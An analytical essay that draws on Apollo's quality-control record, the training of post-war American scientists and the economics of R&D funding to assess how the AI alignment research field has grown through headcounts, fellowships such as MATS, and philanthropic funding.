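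4. A certificate that each rocket stage or spacecraft module was fit to fly.
5. A review of whether each spacecraft and rocket design was safe, with all the main contractors present.
6. A final review before each flight of whether the hardware and facilities were ready.

These checks depended on configuration control, which means keeping an exact record of each vehicle's design and allowing no change without recorded approval. If engineers keep altering a spacecraft, a successful test of one is weaker evidence that the next will work. From late 1964 Shea had a board to approve changes, but it could not stop them immediately. When he visited Honeywell in May 1965, he found that half of the stabilisation and control circuitry for the later command module was new and only a fifth was unchanged. He accepted that many of the changes were needed, but thought engineers had used the new version as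 an excuse for others. On the lunar module, NASA told its engineers to propose changes only to correct flaws, not to improve the hardware.

Government inspectors also checked work in the contractors' plants. Engineers at NASA's rocket centre in Huntsville went further and completely dismantled the S-II stages that North American delivered. This was slow and very expensive, and James Webb, the head of NASA, told von Braun that they had to trust American industry. American Spacecraft recounts that one of the engineers then showed Webb a rag and said they found things like it inside the stages. They compromised on spending 10 per cent of NASA's funding on keeping its own experts and checking contractors.

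In 1965, tanks that Bell Aerospace Systems supplied to North American for the command and service modules kept failing on the ground. The tanks held oxidizer, the chemical that made the fuel burn in the small steering thrusters. Bell's attempts to fix them seemed disorganised. Investigators eventually found that the oxidizer, nitrogen tetroxide, contained too little of another nitrogen oxide, which made the metal crack under stress. NASA's contractors then specified the oxidizer's composition more exactly and controlled it, and the tanks stopped failing.

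Testing caught the fault before a crew depended on the tank, but experts had to investigate to find the cause. The specification for the oxidizer inside the tank was missing a requirement, so inspecting the tank against its drawings would not have been enough. Once engineers had corrected the specification, everyone who supplied or handled the oxidizer had to follow it. The tank still had to pass the remaining checkpoints as part of a complete spacecraft.

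After the fire NASA tightened these controls. It strictly limited flammable material in the cabin, ordered a quick-opening hatch, and set up a flight safety office independent of the people running the programme. North American gave each spacecraft its own manager and team, and made individual inspectors responsible for the work they checked. Its electricians had to account for every tool.

### How old were the mission controllers?

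People often say the average age in mission control was 28, though some say 26. The figure usually refers to the flight controllers in Houston when Apollo 11 splashed down in July 1969. It rarely comes with a list of the people counted, so it is unclear whether it includes the flight directors or the specialists in the back rooms who advised the controllers.

The figure is plausible for the controllers. Steve Bales, who monitored the lunar module's guidance during the landing, was 26, and Jack Garman, who advised him on the module's computer, was 24. But the figure does not represent all of NASA, which also employed many engineers who had been working since the 1940s or 1950s.

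Their supervisors were older. Gene Kranz, the flight director for the landing, was 35 and had worked on Mercury. Christopher Kraft, who ran flight operations, was 45, and Robert Gilruth, the head of the centre, was 55.

The controllers had also practised a great deal. In a simulation shortly before the flight, the instructors set off a computer alarm and Bales called off the landing. They told him afterwards that he should have continued. Kranz then had the team work out how to respond to every such alarm, and Garman listed the responses. When a similar alarm went off during the real landing, Garman recognised it and Bales let the landing continue. Their seniors had made Garman and Bales, both in their twenties, prepare for that judgement.

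### The oxygen tank on Apollo 13

Apollo 13's service module carried very cold oxygen in two tanks, with electric heaters to keep up the pressure and fans to stir the contents. A fault in one tank got through every check over about five years.

| Date | What happened | Why nobody caught it |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | North American raised the voltage for the heaters on the launch pad from 28 to 65. Beech Aircraft, which made the tank, kept safety switches designed for 28 volts | Reviewers at Beech, North American and NASA all missed the mismatch |
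| Before delivery | The tank passed its tests | No test made the switches open while carrying the full current at 65 volts |
| October 1968 | Workers taking the tank out of another spacecraft left a bolt in place, and its shelf dropped about five centimetres. This may have loosened a filling tube | The checks that followed could not reveal a loose tube inside |
| March 1970 | The tank would not empty properly after a rehearsal, so the launch team ran the heaters for eight hours to boil off the oxygen. The switches welded shut | The temperature gauge stopped at about 27°C, and nobody noticed from the heater current that the switches had not opened |
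| 13 April 1970 | The crew turned on the fans. Damaged wires short-circuited and set fire to their insulation | Nobody could inspect the inside of the tank in flight |

The heaters had probably raised parts of the tank's interior to more than 500°C, which ruined the insulation on the fan wires. When the tank burst, it also damaged the other oxygen system, and the command module lost most of its power. The crew gave up the landing and used the lunar module as a lifeboat to get home.

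Configuration control is meant to prevent mistakes like the one in 1965. One company changed a specification, another made the part, and nobody applied the change to a small switch. Earlier Apollo spacecraft had apparently flown with the same mismatch, which did no harm because nobody had run their heaters for so long on the ground. The tank also combined oxygen, electrical wiring and flammable material, as the cabin had in 1967. NASA had dealt with that danger in the cabin but not inside the tank.

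### Judging the record

Apollo landed six crews on the Moon in seven attempts, and every crew it launched came home alive. Seven attempts are too few to measure reliability well. A programme with only a 60 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have about a one-in-six chance of achieving at least six landings in seven. But the other flights and extensive ground testing also suggest that the hardware was good.

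That record began after three men died in a fire during a rehearsal on the ground, and their deaths led to stricter controls. The delay after the fire also gave the lunar module, the Saturn V and the computers time to catch up. Some of the success came from the workforce's long hours. George Skurla, who ran Grumman's lunar module work at the Cape, estimated that NASA paid for no more than about 70 per cent of the effort that went into Apollo, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The landings show that these people could build reliable spacecraft when others checked their work closely, but they are much weaker evidence of how good the average recruit was.

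NASA could judge the work fairly well because bad hardware often fails in ways anyone can see. A tank cracks, or an inspector finds that a part doesn't match its drawing, which he can do without being able to design the part. Phillips could look at rejected parts, hours of unfinished work and missed delivery dates. After the fire, the review board burned a full-scale mock-up of the cabin and closely reproduced what had happened.

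Even so, tests could miss a fault if they left out the conditions that caused it. Engineers had tested the cabin's materials separately, and the oxygen tank had passed tests that did not put the full load on its switches. Open-ended research is harder to check because there is often no drawing to compare the result with. A weak paper can look finished, it may take years to find out whether its main idea was useful, and the few experts best able to judge it may already be short of time. Alignment research has this problem because it has no agreed test of success. Someone who quickly doubled the size of a research group would have no measure like the number of rejected parts for judging the new people's work.

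## 1945–1971: Training and paying more scientists and engineers

Apollo's contractors could move engineers onto NASA work quickly because others had trained them years before. After 1945 the federal government tried to increase the total supply of scientists and engineers. It paid for students' education and spent more on research, which created jobs and raised pay. Neither method could produce physicists much faster than universities could train them, and a doctorate usually took about five years after a first degree.

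### Three ways of paying for students

The GI Bill was by far the largest of the student programmes, although Congress passed it in 1944 to help returning servicemen, not to produce engineers. It paid up to $500 a year for a veteran's tuition, plus a living allowance that began at $50 a month for a single man. Veterans could study for a year plus the length of their service, up to four years in all. About 2.2 million veterans of the Second World War went to college on the bill, and millions more took other kinds of training. The education benefits cost about $14.5 billion, more than six times as much as the Manhattan Project.

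Veterans on the GI Bill chose their own subjects, and many chose engineering. American universities awarded about 52,000 bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1950, roughly three times the number before the war. Some of these men would have gone to college anyway, so the total overstates the Bill's effect.

The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 was more deliberate. Congress passed it eleven months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and authorised about $1 billion over four years, including $295 million for student loans of up to $1,000 a year. The Act also created 5,500 three-year graduate fellowships, each paying $2,000 to $2,400 a year. These were open to historians as well as physicists and favoured people who wanted to teach in colleges, so many of the fellows were unlikely to work on rockets.

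NASA started its Sustaining University Program in 1962, with grants for about 100 doctoral students at ten universities. It hoped eventually to help produce 1,000 doctorates a year. By the time the programme closed, it had supported around 5,000 graduate students at a cost of roughly $100 million, or $20,000 each. It had also paid for university research and buildings.

The dates show how much of this could have helped Apollo:

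| Programme | First students | Likely first graduates | Apollo at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI Bill | 1944–1946 | Bachelor's degrees by 1950; doctorates in the early 1950s | More than ten years before the lunar decision |
| 1958 Act, loans | 1959 | Bachelor's degrees in 1963 | Contractors still hiring quickly |
| 1958 Act, fellowships | 1959 | Doctorates from 1962 to 1964 | Contractors still hiring quickly |
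| NASA's student grants | 1962 | Doctorates from 1965 to 1967 | Employment at or past its peak |

The GI Bill helped staff Apollo because it came so early. A veteran who finished his degree in 1950 had eleven years' experience when Kennedy announced the lunar goal. The 1958 Act could supply some junior engineers and a few thousand people with doctorates. It also gave schools money for science teaching, but a 14-year-old who benefited in 1958 would have left college in 1966 at the earliest. Most of the 5,000 students NASA itself funded finished when its contractors were already shedding staff. Even if all of them had gone straight to work on NASA's programmes, they would have made up only about 5 per cent of the 91,700 scientists and engineers there in 1966.

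Paul Dussault, one of the engineers NASA interviewed for its history of the period, fits this pattern. He served as a paratrooper during the Korean War, studied aeronautical engineering at the University of Illinois, and ran out of money halfway through a master's degree. NASA hired him without a doctorate in the summer of 1960 to work at its rocket centre in Huntsville. Years later, a NASA fellowship helped him finish a doctorate at Stanford, where he worked out how a satellite could relay messages from astronauts behind the Moon. He urged NASA to use the idea, but the landings were already under way, and a senior manager sent him a very short reply.

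### How fast the number of doctorates grew

Physics grew faster than any other American science in these years. David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, reports in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012) that the number of physics doctorates awarded each year doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951. At the pace of the 1930s, doubling would have taken 18 years. By the mid-1950s, universities were awarding as many physics doctorates every two years as they had in total from 1861 to 1929.

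A doubling every 1.7 years is growth of about 50 per cent a year, close to the rate at which Apollo's contractors grew. But the rate is for new doctorates, not working physicists. It is also measured from 1945, when the war had interrupted many students' degrees, so some of the first increase was probably people finishing degrees they had begun before the war.

The number of working scientists and engineers grew much more slowly. Kaiser puts those with doctorates at 45,000 in 1950 and 106,000 in 1963, an increase of 136 per cent, or 6.8 per cent a year, while the labour force grew by 17 per cent over the whole period. The number of scientists and engineers whom contractors employed on NASA work grew by 58 per cent a year from 1960 to 1965, more than eight times as fast.

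Other countries' experience suggests that policy made a difference. In Britain, physics doctorates grew at the same rate as doctorates in all subjects in the decade after Sputnik. The Soviet Union, which had far more control over what its students did, came closest to the American pattern. Its supply of new physicists grew by 10.7 per cent a year between 1951 and 1974.

### What larger classes did to teaching

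Courses in quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms and smaller particles behave, show well how growth affected teaching. Students have to learn to calculate with the theory, but it also raises questions that calculation does not settle. For example, it predicts only the probability of each result, and physicists have argued since the 1920s about what that means. When Oppenheimer taught the subject at Berkeley in the 1930s, to classes of about two dozen, he spent several lectures on such questions before the first practical calculation.

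By the mid-1950s a first-year graduate course typically had 40 to 60 students, and at Berkeley and MIT it had more than 100. Berkeley's head of department called this "a disgrace". In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) compared lecture notes from departments where classes had grown with notes from departments where they were still small. Where enrolment was three times as large, lecturers spent about a fifth as much of their time on quantum theory's conceptual puzzles.

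Exams changed too. From 1929, students at the California Institute of Technology kept shared notebooks of the questions that professors asked in oral exams. In the 1930s the questions included what the theory's equations meant and what counts as an observation. In 1953 a student who had prepared for such questions complained that his effort had been "of no use in the exam", which consisted of standard calculations. By the mid-1950s essay questions about interpretation had also disappeared from written exams at several leading universities.

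Physicists in the 1950s also had more standard calculations to teach than their predecessors, and many had spent the war solving practical problems in a hurry. These changes are other possible explanations, but they affected small departments as well as large ones. Lothar Nordheim, who had directed the physics division at Oak Ridge and soon went to work on the hydrogen bomb, taught a class of a dozen at Duke University in 1950. Despite his wartime work, he asked in his first lecture how the theory affected the idea of cause and effect, and he devoted two more lectures to a single puzzling experiment.

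The comparison shows only a correlation. Departments that stayed small may have differed in other ways, such as attracting professors who liked philosophy. Lecture notes also record what a professor said, not what students understood, and Kaiser did not test whether students from large classes later did worse research. Those students may well have been better at the calculations that most jobs required.

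His evidence shows more clearly how teaching can change without anyone lowering a formal standard. A lecturer can show a hundred students how to find an electron's energy and mark their answers quickly, but discussing an unsettled question with each of them, or judging a hundred essays on it, is much harder. Students from large and small classes earned the same degree, but those from the larger classes had probably had less practice with problems that lacked a standard method.

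### How much research the money bought

A government that wants more research can also pay for it and hope that better pay will bring in more people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked whether American spending on research and development (R&D) had worked this way. He used a large government household survey to follow the pay of scientists and engineers as federal spending rose and fell. His data covered 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999).

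He found that a 10 per cent rise in government R&D spending raised these workers' pay by about 3 per cent. The effect was larger in fields close to defence. Between 1980 and 1984, federal R&D spending rose by 11 per cent relative to the economy, and he estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. Electrical and mechanical engineers also gained, but civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did much less defence work, did not. This makes it less likely that pay rose because of something that affected all engineers.

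Suppose a laboratory spends its whole research budget on pay. If the budget rises by 20 per cent and researchers' pay rises by 8 per cent, the laboratory can employ about 11 per cent more researchers (1.20 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 1.11), rather than the 20 per cent more it could have employed at the old pay. The loss is smaller if some of the budget goes on equipment whose price has not changed. Freeman and Salzman, in *Engineering in a Global Economy*, put pay at about three-quarters of R&D spending. At that share, costs rise by 6 per cent and the laboratory gets about 13 per cent more research.

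The same calculation with Goolsbee's own figures gives 7 or 8 per cent more research for 10 per cent more money. That agrees with his conclusion that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Most of the extra money still bought research, since pay rose by an average of 3 per cent for each 10 per cent rise in spending. These figures don't support the report in Forbes ASAP that most of the money had gone on higher salaries.

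Goolsbee also argued that federal spending pushes up pay at firms that get none of it, so those firms can afford less research. The Killian committee had a similar worry about Apollo.

His results are limited because federal R&D spending had only a few large swings in those years and a survey of ordinary households includes few physicists. Some of the higher pay may have gone to people who were working harder or had moved into more senior jobs. He also accepted that higher pay could attract more students into science over time, which would weaken the effect on pay.

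Later work disputes the idea that government research crowds out private research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied industries across many rich countries, and firms in France. It estimated the causal effect of government funding by using changes in defence research, which governments make largely for military reasons. It found that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded R&D raised privately funded R&D in the same industry or firm by 5 to 6 per cent. An earlier summary of the paper, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, adds that firms employed more researchers, not just paid them more.

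Both findings could be right. An aircraft industry that wins government contracts can expand its research by hiring engineers from carmakers, even if the country has no more engineers than before. Over a longer period, the number of engineers can grow too. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every large post-war change in the research budgets of five American agencies. They found that more non-defence research eventually raised innovation and business productivity, with estimated returns of 140 to 210 per cent. Gains that large would be hard to explain if higher pay had absorbed nearly all the money.

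### Romer's case for paying for training

Paul Romer, an economist then at Stanford, argued in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001) that tax credits and research grants raise the demand for scientists but do little to increase their number. Total spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay, so if the number cannot change, all extra spending must go into pay. Romer wanted the United States government to go back to subsidising supply, as it had after Sputnik.

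He blamed universities for much of the slow response. Among white students entering American colleges in the 1990s, 12 per cent planned to take a degree in natural science and 9 per cent in engineering, but only 8 per cent of graduates had taken one in natural science and 5 per cent in engineering. A university with a fixed number of science professors has little reason to welcome more science students, and strict marking helps to keep them away. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English.

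Students also knew little about what a science career would pay. Romer had an assistant request application material from 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering. None of them sent figures on graduates' salaries, but seven of the ten business schools the assistant wrote to did so without further prompting.

Romer proposed paying universities $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree they awarded, or about $1 billion a year for 100,000 more degrees. He saw that universities might respond by relabelling other degrees or making science courses easier, so he wanted national exams to measure what graduates had learned. He also proposed new fellowships worth $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study.

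The exams would help protect basic competence, but their questions need answers that markers can agree on. Judging from Kaiser's evidence, a university under pressure to expand could get its students through such exams and still give them less practice with open questions.

Romer's figures also show that a growing supply of scientists can be trained for the wrong jobs. In the early 1980s, universities employed about 17,000 scientists and engineers who had earned doctorates in the previous three years, and half of them had faculty jobs. By 1995 universities employed 23,000, but still only about 8,500 had faculty jobs. Federal research grants had paid for more doctoral students without creating permanent posts for them. Romer thought these people could be useful in industry, but their training had prepared them mainly for universities.

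His claim that supply responds weakly applied mostly to Americans. Between 1986 and 1995, annual doctorates in science and engineering rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 among citizens, but doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 among non-citizens. A country that admits foreign students and researchers can expand its scientific workforce faster than its own schools allow, though the world as a whole can't do this.

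### Shortages that turn into surpluses

Another problem with subsidising supply is that students respond to the current job market but graduate into a later one. Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, described this in 1971 with what economists call a cobweb model. Freeman and Salzman call engineering the prime example.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose employers hire 1,000 new engineers a year at normal pay, until a new programme raises the number they want to 1,200. Each 1 per cent that pay rises above normal reduces the number they want by 10 and persuades 8 more students to start a four-year degree. At first there are still only 1,000 graduates, so pay rises to 20 per cent above normal, which attracts 160 more students. Four years later there are 1,160 graduates, and employers will hire them all only if pay falls to 4 per cent above normal. Fewer students then start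 degrees, so after another four years pay is back up to about 17 per cent above normal. The swings gradually shrink, and pay settles at about 11 per cent above normal.

The result is much worse if the programme has ended by the time the extra students graduate. There are then 1,160 graduates, but employers want only 1,000 at normal pay, so pay has to fall to 16 per cent below normal. In practice employers seldom cut salaries that far, so some graduates don't find engineering jobs.

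In the model, students expect current pay to last. This is too simple, since some will notice that their classes are crowded and expect pay to fall. The cycle also needs a trigger, which need not be a change in pay. The GI Bill produced the peak of 52,000 engineering degrees in 1950 because so many veterans started college together. By 1954 the number had fallen to about 22,000, and employers were soon complaining of a shortage.

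### The job losses around 1970

Space funding began to shrink before the first Moon landing. NASA records that Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him in 1965 to limit the space budget because they feared that the Vietnam War and his social programmes would cause inflation. The number of scientists and engineers whom contractors employed on NASA work fell by a third between 1966 and 1968. Military orders and airliner sales then fell too. Employment in the whole aerospace industry dropped from about 1.5 million in 1968 to a little over 900,000 in 1972, and Boeing cut its workforce around Seattle from about 100,000 to under 40,000.

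Physicists also had trouble finding work. At the American Physical Society's annual meeting in 1968, nearly 1,000 people applied for 253 advertised jobs. At its meeting in April 1970, 1,010 people were looking for work and employers advertised only 63 jobs. These figures leave out jobs that employers filled in other ways, but such a large drop in two years still suggests that jobs for physicists had become scarcer.

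Freeman's model explains part of this. Someone who finished a physics doctorate in 1970 had probably started in about 1965, when space and defence work was plentiful. The number of new doctorates kept rising after jobs became scarce, from just over 1,500 in 1968 to a peak of about 1,600 a year at the start of the 1970s. It then fell to about 1,000 a year by the end of the decade. Students did respond to the shortage of jobs, but most of those already several years into a degree finished it.

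The model doesn't explain why jobs disappeared. The government had cut its spending, and physics depended heavily on government money. The armed forces had provided 98 per cent of the funding for academic physics research in 1954 (Kaiser 2020, *Cold War Classroom*). In aerospace, many of those who lost their jobs were experienced engineers who would have lost them even if no extra students had graduated. The surplus was caused mainly by a fall in demand, though delayed supply made it larger and longer.

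The losses were also uneven. About 3 per cent of American engineers were unemployed in 1971, compared with about 6 per cent of all workers. That rate was high for engineers, and the situation was much worse for those who had specialised in rockets and owned a house near the factory.

Petroleum engineering is a more recent test of how students respond to pay. Oil companies raised starting salaries in the early 2000s after decades of little hiring. The number of graduates began to rise within two or three years, and by 2012 it was five times as high as in 2005–06, according to Freeman and Salzman. So the supply of engineers can respond strongly to pay, at least in a small field where a bachelor's degree is enough. Two of the largest departments, both in Texas, limited their growth because they feared a glut of graduates, but other universities took the students.

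Funding has also risen suddenly in biomedical research, where people train for much longer. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, between 1998 and 2003, and the government then kept it roughly flat. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found that the surge and the slowdown caused serious problems for researchers and did little to improve young scientists' careers. When grants became scarcer, each applicant sent in more proposals, which left scientists with more of them to review. Freeman and Van Reenen recommended raising research budgets smoothly towards a chosen share of national income, with temporary money to keep laboratories going when a grant runs out.

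## 2010–2026: Who works on alignment and how they enter the field

Alignment research grew without an equivalent of the GI Bill to pay for its students or of NASA to hire them. In 2010 the organisations in the field were two small institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and a new company, DeepMind. Someone who was around at the time later guessed that at most 30 people were researching catastrophic risks from AI in 2015. By 2022 there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 there were about 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work.

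These totals come from one person's lists of organisations. For the 2025 count, the compiler searched the web for groups working on AI safety, then guessed intuitively from each group's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications how many people worked on AI safety full time. The technical list has 68 active organisations with 620 full-time-equivalent staff, although Apart Research appears twice. The larger entries include the British government's AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40, Google DeepMind with 30, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, with 31.

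Most of these people are probably engineers or research scientists. The list also includes organisations that mainly train newcomers, such as MATS, so it overstates the number of researchers at the organisations it covers. About three-fifths of the staff are at organisations that opened in 2022 or later. Most do experiments on existing models or study what goes on inside them. Only three groups, with eight people in total, work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would behave.

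### How fast the field has grown

An exponential curve fitted to data from 2010 to 2025 shows technical staff growing by 21 per cent a year. But the compiler assumed that every organisation had its present number of staff from the year it opened. DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, which can't be right. Because the assumption inflates the field's past size, the estimated growth rate is too low.

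Staff numbers at these organisations have probably grown by between 15 and 26 per cent a year since 2022. The higher rate assumes a rise from 300 to 600 FTEs in three years, but the 2022 count missed some groups that already existed, so part of that rise comes from better searching. The lower rate is based on the 2025 list's backdated staff numbers, which imply about 400 FTEs in 2022.

NASA's own staff of scientists and engineers grew by 26 per cent a year between 1960 and 1966. Alignment research may therefore have grown nearly as fast in percentage terms, though it started with less than a tenth as many people. AI companies have grown much faster than either. OpenAI went from about 300 employees of all kinds in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78 per cent a year.

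### People the count misses

A count of staff at AI safety organisations leaves out many people who do the work elsewhere. A university researcher who spends half her time on methods for keeping models honest may still call herself a language-model researcher, and so not be counted. The technical list has only one Chinese research group, at Peking University, although other Chinese groups describe their work as AI safety. It also seems to undercount staff at some of the organisations it includes. The list gives 10 technical staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a member of the center put the number at about 18.

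Conference papers suggest that there are many missing academics. Researchers used a language model to sort the 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. They found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, before the last of that year's conferences had taken place. Safety's share of all papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent. The researchers retrieved the full text of 954 of the 2026 safety papers and could link only 150 to a safety organisation or funder.

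That leaves about 800 papers by people whom a list of safety organisations would probably miss. If we assume each paper took half a year of one person's time, they would add 400 FTEs. The model classified each paper from its title and abstract, so some of the 800 may have little to do with alignment. The group also estimates that it missed about a tenth of the links to safety organisations. But even a much smaller addition would make the field noticeably larger than 600.

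The leading AI companies don't publish figures for their safety staff. After they declined to give her numbers for her column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of the column, reports that the firm found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

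Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three offered its own figure. The companies may be right, since a web search will miss people with vague job titles. But Glass.ai also counted security staff, people protecting users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report software faults for a reward. Many of these people don't do alignment research.

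The September 2025 count includes only 85 technical FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Replacing that figure with Glass.ai's 373 would raise the technical total to about 900, and adding 400 for academics would raise it to 1,300. This calculation is rough because the figures use different definitions, so it shows only that the real total could easily be twice the count. The compiler has also raised the estimate for 2016, from fewer than 50 technical researchers in the 2022 version to more than 100 in the 2025 version, though the backdating of staff numbers accounts for some of the increase.

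The non-technical figure of 500 probably overcounts some groups. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. But it leaves out Anthropic's policy staff. People who study hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable count in spring 2026.

### From a course to a job

The usual way into technical work has several steps. A newcomer might take an online course from BlueDot Impact, learn the engineering at the ARENA bootcamp, and do a part-time project with SPAR, a remote programme. The next step is a full-time research fellowship such as MATS, followed by a junior job. Few people take every step, and some with a strong record in machine learning go straight to a job.

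A MATS fellow works on a research project for about ten weeks under a mentor, usually a researcher at an AI company, a university or a non-profit. MATS (2026) offered fellows in its autumn programme $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and money for computing. This was its first autumn programme, and part of a move to three programmes a year. Some fellows continue their projects for another six months or more.

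Three of its summer programmes, as MATS's *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* describe them, show how it has grown:

| Summer | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors rose fourteenfold in four years, while the number of fellows only about quadrupled. Some mentors share a group of fellows, so the last column doesn't show how much attention each fellow gets. But to expand, a programme with 1.2 fellows per mentor needs almost as many new mentors as new fellows, unless mentors go back to taking four at a time.

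Getting in has become much harder. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent of those who began an application and about 7 per cent of those who finished one. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) gives 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 1,454 a year earlier, and about 120 offers, or 5 per cent. Anthropic's fellowship is even more selective. One of its fellows reported that it chose 32 people from over 2,000 applications, or under 1.6 per cent.

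Applicants to the winter 2027 MATS programme first submit written answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass may then have to take a three-to-five-hour coding test if they want to do experimental work. Mentors interview the applicants they like or set them additional tasks, and MATS then matches applicants with mentors using rankings from both.

These rates don't show how many good applicants the field turns away. Someone MATS rejects can apply to five other fellowships and then to MATS again, and each failed attempt adds a rejection to the statistics. Strong candidates stop applying once a programme accepts them, so weaker ones account for a larger share of applications than of applicants. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. A persistent applicant's chance of eventually getting in somewhere is therefore higher than 5 per cent, though nobody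 has published how much higher.

Still, several mentors have publicly praised the quality of applicants, and a small team reading thousands of applications is bound to make mistakes. Even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, so the fellowships probably reject some people who would have done useful research. But many programmes also leave places unfilled, which suggests that their staff think the supply of good applicants is limited.

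### More fellows than jobs

More than 20 research fellowships expected to take a total of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. That is three to four times the 620 technical FTEs in the 2025 count, which at first seems implausibly high for a single year's intake.

Part of the explanation is that the 620 figure counts full-time equivalents (FTEs) over a year, whereas a fellowship lasts a few months and is often part-time. If 2,000 to 2,500 fellows each worked full time for ten weeks, that would be about 385 to 480 FTEs. The real figure is probably lower, because SPAR, which accepted about 300 people in a single round in 2025, is remote and lets people take part alongside a job or a degree.

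Some of the fellows study policy rather than machine learning. The field's 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships train perhaps 500 people a year. If the total includes them, 1,500 to 2,000 of the fellows are technical.

Many of these people are also counted more than once. The usual route encourages people to do one programme after another, and SPAR has accepted people who had already completed it or had published several safety papers. No programme publishes how many of its fellows attended another in the same year. If each person did one and a half fellowships on average, which is only a guess, the 1,500 to 2,000 places would go to 1,000 to 1,300 people.

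The 2025 count of technical researchers probably misses many alumni of the MATS fellowship, especially those who work alone or at universities. MATS has supported more than 630 researchers since it began (MATS, 2026). Even if 230 of them joined in 2026 and only three-quarters of the other 400 stayed in the field, those 300 people would equal about half of the 2025 count. One fellowship could conceivably have trained half the field, since MATS has been running since the field was very small, but an undercount is more likely.

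These corrections make the figures much more plausible, but there still aren't enough jobs for the fellows. A field of 1,300 people growing by 26 per cent a year adds about 340 people a year, so there would be three or four new fellows for each additional job. Departures create some openings, and some fellows are students who will spend several more years on a degree. New funding could also make 2026 an unusually good year for hiring. Even so, the numbers are hard to reconcile unless many fellows leave the field or go from one short programme to the next.

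That would look something like the academic job market of the early 1990s that Romer described, with far more people finishing training than there were permanent posts. Fellowships take months rather than years, so people who don't find a job lose less. They can usually go back to software or machine learning, where pay is good.

### The money

A lack of money is not the main reason jobs are scarce. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security, and the training and support of newcomers, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. A tally of its published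 grants for 2025 is higher, at about $400 million, probably because it includes other AI work such as policy.

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work in August 2026 alone. It also describes a grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that aims to expand alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years to the established laboratory Redwood Research, which had 10 full-time-equivalent staff in the 2025 count.

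Other known funders gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, though a few grants appear twice in these totals because one funder passed money through another. The 2026 figure includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

Coefficient Giving's commitments for this work have risen about sixfold in two years, while the number of technical staff took three years to double. Some of the extra money can go to things other than hiring. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for more computing, and for higher salaries so they can compete for talented staff. Goolsbee found that part of any rise in government research spending went into scientists' pay, and something similar may be happening in alignment research.

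### Which people are scarce

If money is plentiful and thousands of people want to join, something else must be slowing the field down. Some people in the field say it lacks experienced researchers who can supervise others, some say it lacks managers and organisers, and some say it lacks people who can decide which projects to fund.

The evidence usually cited for a shortage of supervisors comes from MATS's interviews with employers and funders. MATS concluded that the shortage makes employers extremely selective, which keeps promising candidates out. An organisation with one overworked senior researcher can't easily take on three juniors who need weekly guidance, so it waits for someone who can work alone. This is sensible for each organisation, but if they all do it, few juniors get the experience they need to become supervisors. The field's youth makes this account more believable, since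 it had perhaps 30 researchers in 2015 and few people can have worked in it for ten years.

More people have applied to mentor at MATS in recent rounds than it has taken on. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS expected to take only 80 fellows, so it had nearly three offers of supervision for each place. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 served. MATS accepted all prospective mentors in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent for winter 2026.

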